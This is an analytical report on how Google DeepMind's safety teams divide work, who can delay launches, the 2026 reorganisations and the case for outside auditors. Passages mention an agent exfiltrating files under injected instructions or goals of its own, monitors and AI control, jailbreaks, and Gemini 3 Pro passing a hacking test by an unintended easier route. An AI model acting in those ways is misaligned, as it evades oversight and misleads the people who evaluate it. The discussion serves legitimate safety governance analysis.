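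The AGI team has its own defensive group, Frontier Safety Loss of Control. In June 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for an engineer to join the group and help Google prepare for using potentially misaligned AI systems internally. So the Gemini Safety group defends mainly against people who misuse a model, while the AGI team's group defends mainly against a model that pursues goals of its own.

### The division as models become agents

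Agents make this division of work harder to maintain. An agent that copies confidential files to an outside server may be following an attacker's hidden instructions, misreading its task or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The action looks the same in each case, and a monitor has to catch it before anyone knows the reason.

The 2026 job notices suggest that the teams' skills are converging. Gemini Safety's mitigation team wants to secure agents against long attacks, and Google DeepMind prefers applicants who know about AI control and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, both of which the AGI team researches. The AGI team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the agents the company uses internally. Google DeepMind also plans for Gemini Safety's new senior scientist to work with the AGI team.

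The age of the model is therefore becoming a poor guide to which team does what. Where the AI runs and who has to make the fix work may be a better guide. The AGI team's control work is the more obvious defence against an agent that misbehaves while doing research inside Google. If the same model misbehaved on a customer's computer, Gemini Safety would probably have to correct its training, perhaps with a method the AGI team developed.

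## Who can act on safety findings, and what the later reorganizations changed

The AGI team can advise Google DeepMind not to release a model, but it can't stop the release. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, said this on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, in an interview recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. Shah was speaking for himself, not Google, and he never mentioned Gemini Safety by name. His account of his team's authority may therefore not apply to Gemini Safety, although much of what he said about launches concerns the harms that Gemini Safety works on.

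### Advice without a veto

The most common question from the podcast's audience was whether the AGI team had a hard veto over training or releasing a future AGI. Shah said that the team's role was advisory, and that if Sundar Pichai disagreed with a recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. He also objected that the question treated the team and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the information they need to decide well. This advisory role works as long as executives and safety staff want roughly the same things, but the audience was presumably asking about cases where they don't.

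When Shah thinks something is wrong, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she takes it one level higher and recommends against the launch. Dragan led the AI Safety and Alignment organization in 2024. By the time of the interview, she had become co-lead of Gemini post-training, which Shah said gave her significant influence. Safety training is part of post-training, so Gemini Safety's concerns probably reach her too. One drawback, which Shah didn't discuss, is that she now shares responsibility for finishing the model while also being the first person who has to decide whether a safety concern is serious enough to delay it.

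Some decisions that worry safety staff are about how a model is used rather than how it behaves. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had run the AGI team's steering experiment, resigned in June and said the deal had prompted him to. He had argued his case inside the company for months without success, and had tried to win over Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist.

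### Why filters are easier to change than weights

Even when everyone agrees that a problem is real, fixing it in the model is slow, because Google has to produce a single set of weights that meets every requirement. Shah told 80,000 Hours that there are probably a hundred. The model has to follow instructions, speak many languages, run quickly and behave safely. These abilities all depend on the same weights, so training that improves its replies to people in distress can make it worse at writing poems in Hindi.

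Shah said that such side effects are common and hard to predict. Staff sometimes add a dataset to post-training, find that the model gets worse at something unrelated, and then can't use the dataset. He would find a new dataset fairly compelling if it improved one safety measure by a decent amount without harming the three other measures it seemed most likely to affect. That is a sensible first check, but it leaves most of the hundred requirements untested.

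Filters avoid much of this difficulty because they sit outside the model, and engineers can aim them at a particular kind of prompt. If a filter blocks too much, they can loosen it without retraining the model. This is why Google DeepMind mostly responds to safety problems in released models by changing the filters rather than the weights.

Filters also have drawbacks. Extra steps after the model has written its answer use computing power and make the user wait. Shah also warned that a defence is much harder to install if it has to connect the model's internal workings to the software around it, because that involves many teams. Filters also can't fix some faults. If Gemini refuses a harmless medical question, for example, a filter has nothing useful to block, and Gemini Safety would have to correct the training.

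As a result, Google DeepMind can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah believes the company cares about safety, but he advises outsiders to treat it as apathetic by spelling out exactly what it needs to do and why this won't harm the other requirements.

Jailbreaks show that a known weakness can go unaddressed for a long time. Outside researchers spent a year or two pointing out how easily people could jailbreak the leading models, and some took this as proof that companies were bad at alignment. According to Shah, Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks" because it didn't think the models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry, and it understood safety as protecting users from harm the model caused by accident. By December 2025 the models were more capable and the company was trying to stop jailbreaks. His remark is probably too sweeping, since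 the AGI team had cited Gemini Safety's automated red teaming in 2024. But a team can search for prompts that make a model misbehave without prioritizing defenses against determined attackers, and Gemini Safety's recent focus on high-stakes abuse fits the change he described.

### What can stop a launch

Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind tests for present-day harms before any launch, such as whether the model will help write a suicide note or incite violence. "If the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model," he said. This is the closest thing to a veto in his account. Gemini Safety works on these harms and designs tests of this kind, but Shah didn't say who runs the launch tests or who decides which results are bad enough to stop a launch. He also gave no example of a launch that the tests had stopped.

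Google DeepMind has to repeat these tests for each model because small changes in post-training can have a large effect on a model's willingness to do harm. Shah thinks dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, grow more predictably. For those, a recent test of an earlier model can be enough if the company sets its warning level well below the level it considers dangerous. For example, a model might become dangerous at 80 points on some scale, with the warning level at 60 and gains of at most 10 points between tests. If last month's model scored 55, this month's should score no more than 65, which is above the warning level but well below 80.

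The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument holds only if nobody has underestimated the pace of progress. If models could gain 30 points between tests, the new model might reach 85. Shah himself expects AI to eventually speed up AI research a great deal, which would make a test from a month earlier much weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

He prefers this approach because companies keep launch schedules as short as they can. If a test has to finish before the launch, its designers have a strong incentive to make it fast, though a longer schedule would probably let them make it better. Safety staff can ask for more time, but "it's not an infinite amount". They can't avoid this pressure when testing for present-day harms, because they have to run those tests on the new model itself. The launch schedule therefore constrains Gemini Safety's work more than much of the AGI team's.

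### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind. He and Pichai announced in messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He runs Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Jeff Dean left to start a company.

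Pichai kept the final say over launches, which Shah had already described as his, but the person just below him changed. Shah said that safety was one of the reasons Hassabis founded DeepMind, and Hassabis now advises the laboratory's leaders instead of directing them. The practical difference may be small, because Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while".

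Staff who spoke to Nolan were more worried. Three engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in its research. For a team like Gemini Safety, the power to delay a product matters most, and autonomy in research does not necessarily include it.

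The reorganization came at a time of strong commercial pressure. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people quoted in Cai's *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026) said that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging important AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. Pichai told employees that they had to "accelerate all this work".

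Gemini 3.5 Pro had by then missed three release dates. The engineers who discussed the delays with Nolan blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding, so the delays are not evidence that safety staff held up the model. They suggest, though, that anyone who asked for more testing time that summer would have been asking managers who were already behind schedule.

Pichai and Hassabis mentioned neither Dragan nor any safety team. Google DeepMind was still hiring for Gemini Safety in June 2026, and the AGI team described its current work in July, so both teams existed shortly before the change. It is unclear whether Dragan still co-leads post-training, who heads Gemini Safety, and whether the 2024 AI Safety and Alignment organization still exists as a unit.

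### The move of the AI responsibility team

Later in August the press reported that Google would move a different safety group, the AI responsibility team, out of Google DeepMind. About 90 people were to join global affairs, which handles Google's lobbying and public policy, in a wider reorganization in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026) credits the story to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email announcing the move.

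The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied how chatbots affect users psychologically. Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to work out which questions to ask. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the Journal's report, adds that some members asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind and that the company refused.

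Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This doesn't address the staff's worry, which was about losing access to Gemini's developers rather than to other responsibility teams. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. That only partly addresses the worry, because researchers can use those resources to test a model they have, but not to learn what the developers plan to build next.

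Gemini Safety is not the team that moved. Daily News also reported that groups working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in DeepMind, and Gemini Safety is responsible for model behaviour. This is weak evidence, because Daily News is a brief digest and doesn't name the teams, but it is consistent with the refused transfers, which show that some research groups were staying.

The move could still affect Gemini Safety, whose engineers need to know how much Gemini could help someone build a weapon. It is unclear how the AGI team and the responsibility team divided this testing. If some of the testers now work in global affairs, their findings have to go through more steps before anyone can use them in training.

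### Safety staff and model builders

In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to model development. Two years later it moved a responsibility team out. There are good arguments for both arrangements.

The main argument for closeness is that safety training is hard to do from a distance. A team that wants to change Gemini's answers has to get its data into post-training, find out what else the data changes, and get the cooperation of everyone whose work might suffer. It also has to hear about a new feature early enough to design a test for it. Because Dragan helps run post-training, she can put a fix into the next model, which an outside critic could only ask for.

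But people who work closely with the builders also share their deadlines, and come to see a delay the way the builders do. Shah told 80,000 Hours that outside evaluators would be free of some of the biases that people inside companies have.

Moving a team to global affairs doesn't obviously solve this. The team is further from the launch schedule, but it now belongs to a department whose job includes defending Google's interests with governments. A finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would be awkward there too. The staff's fears are only predictions, and they come from people who didn't want to move, but the team seems to lose access without clearly gaining independence.

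It would probably be better to separate the job of fixing a model's behaviour from the job of deciding whether the fix has worked. The people who make the fix need to be close to the model's developers, which is a good reason to keep Gemini Safety where it is, but those who judge the result should report to someone else. Google DeepMind already separates the jobs to some extent when specialists from outside the development team attack a model before its release.

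### Outside auditors

Shah would go further and have outsiders do the checking. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recommended giving auditors enough access to examine a company's practices in detail and having them publish a report with the sensitive parts removed. He agreed with a comparison to central banks, whose experts are in constant contact with the banks they supervise. He wasn't sure this was possible in the political climate of the time. He also worried about keeping information secret, since details of weapons-related tests are dangerous in themselves and many outside evaluators have weaker security than Google.

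He gave a good example of why published scores aren't enough. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hacking challenges in one of Google DeepMind's tests, but it completed part of the test by an easier route that the designers hadn't intended. Experts judged that it could probably have managed the harder route too, so the company counted the result as a success. Readers of the safety report have to trust that judgement, but an auditor could look at the model's work and question it. Shah said that such a report is mainly meant to record the company's formal decision that a model is safe to release, and less to let outsiders check the work.

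Shah prefers audits to public commitments, partly because a company can usually get out of a commitment if it wants to. He still trusts Google's promises more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because, he says, Google is "very paranoid" about what it says in public. It is also easier for an outsider to check whether a company has let auditors in than whether it is keeping a general promise to be careful, though an audit's value depends on what the company lets the auditors see.
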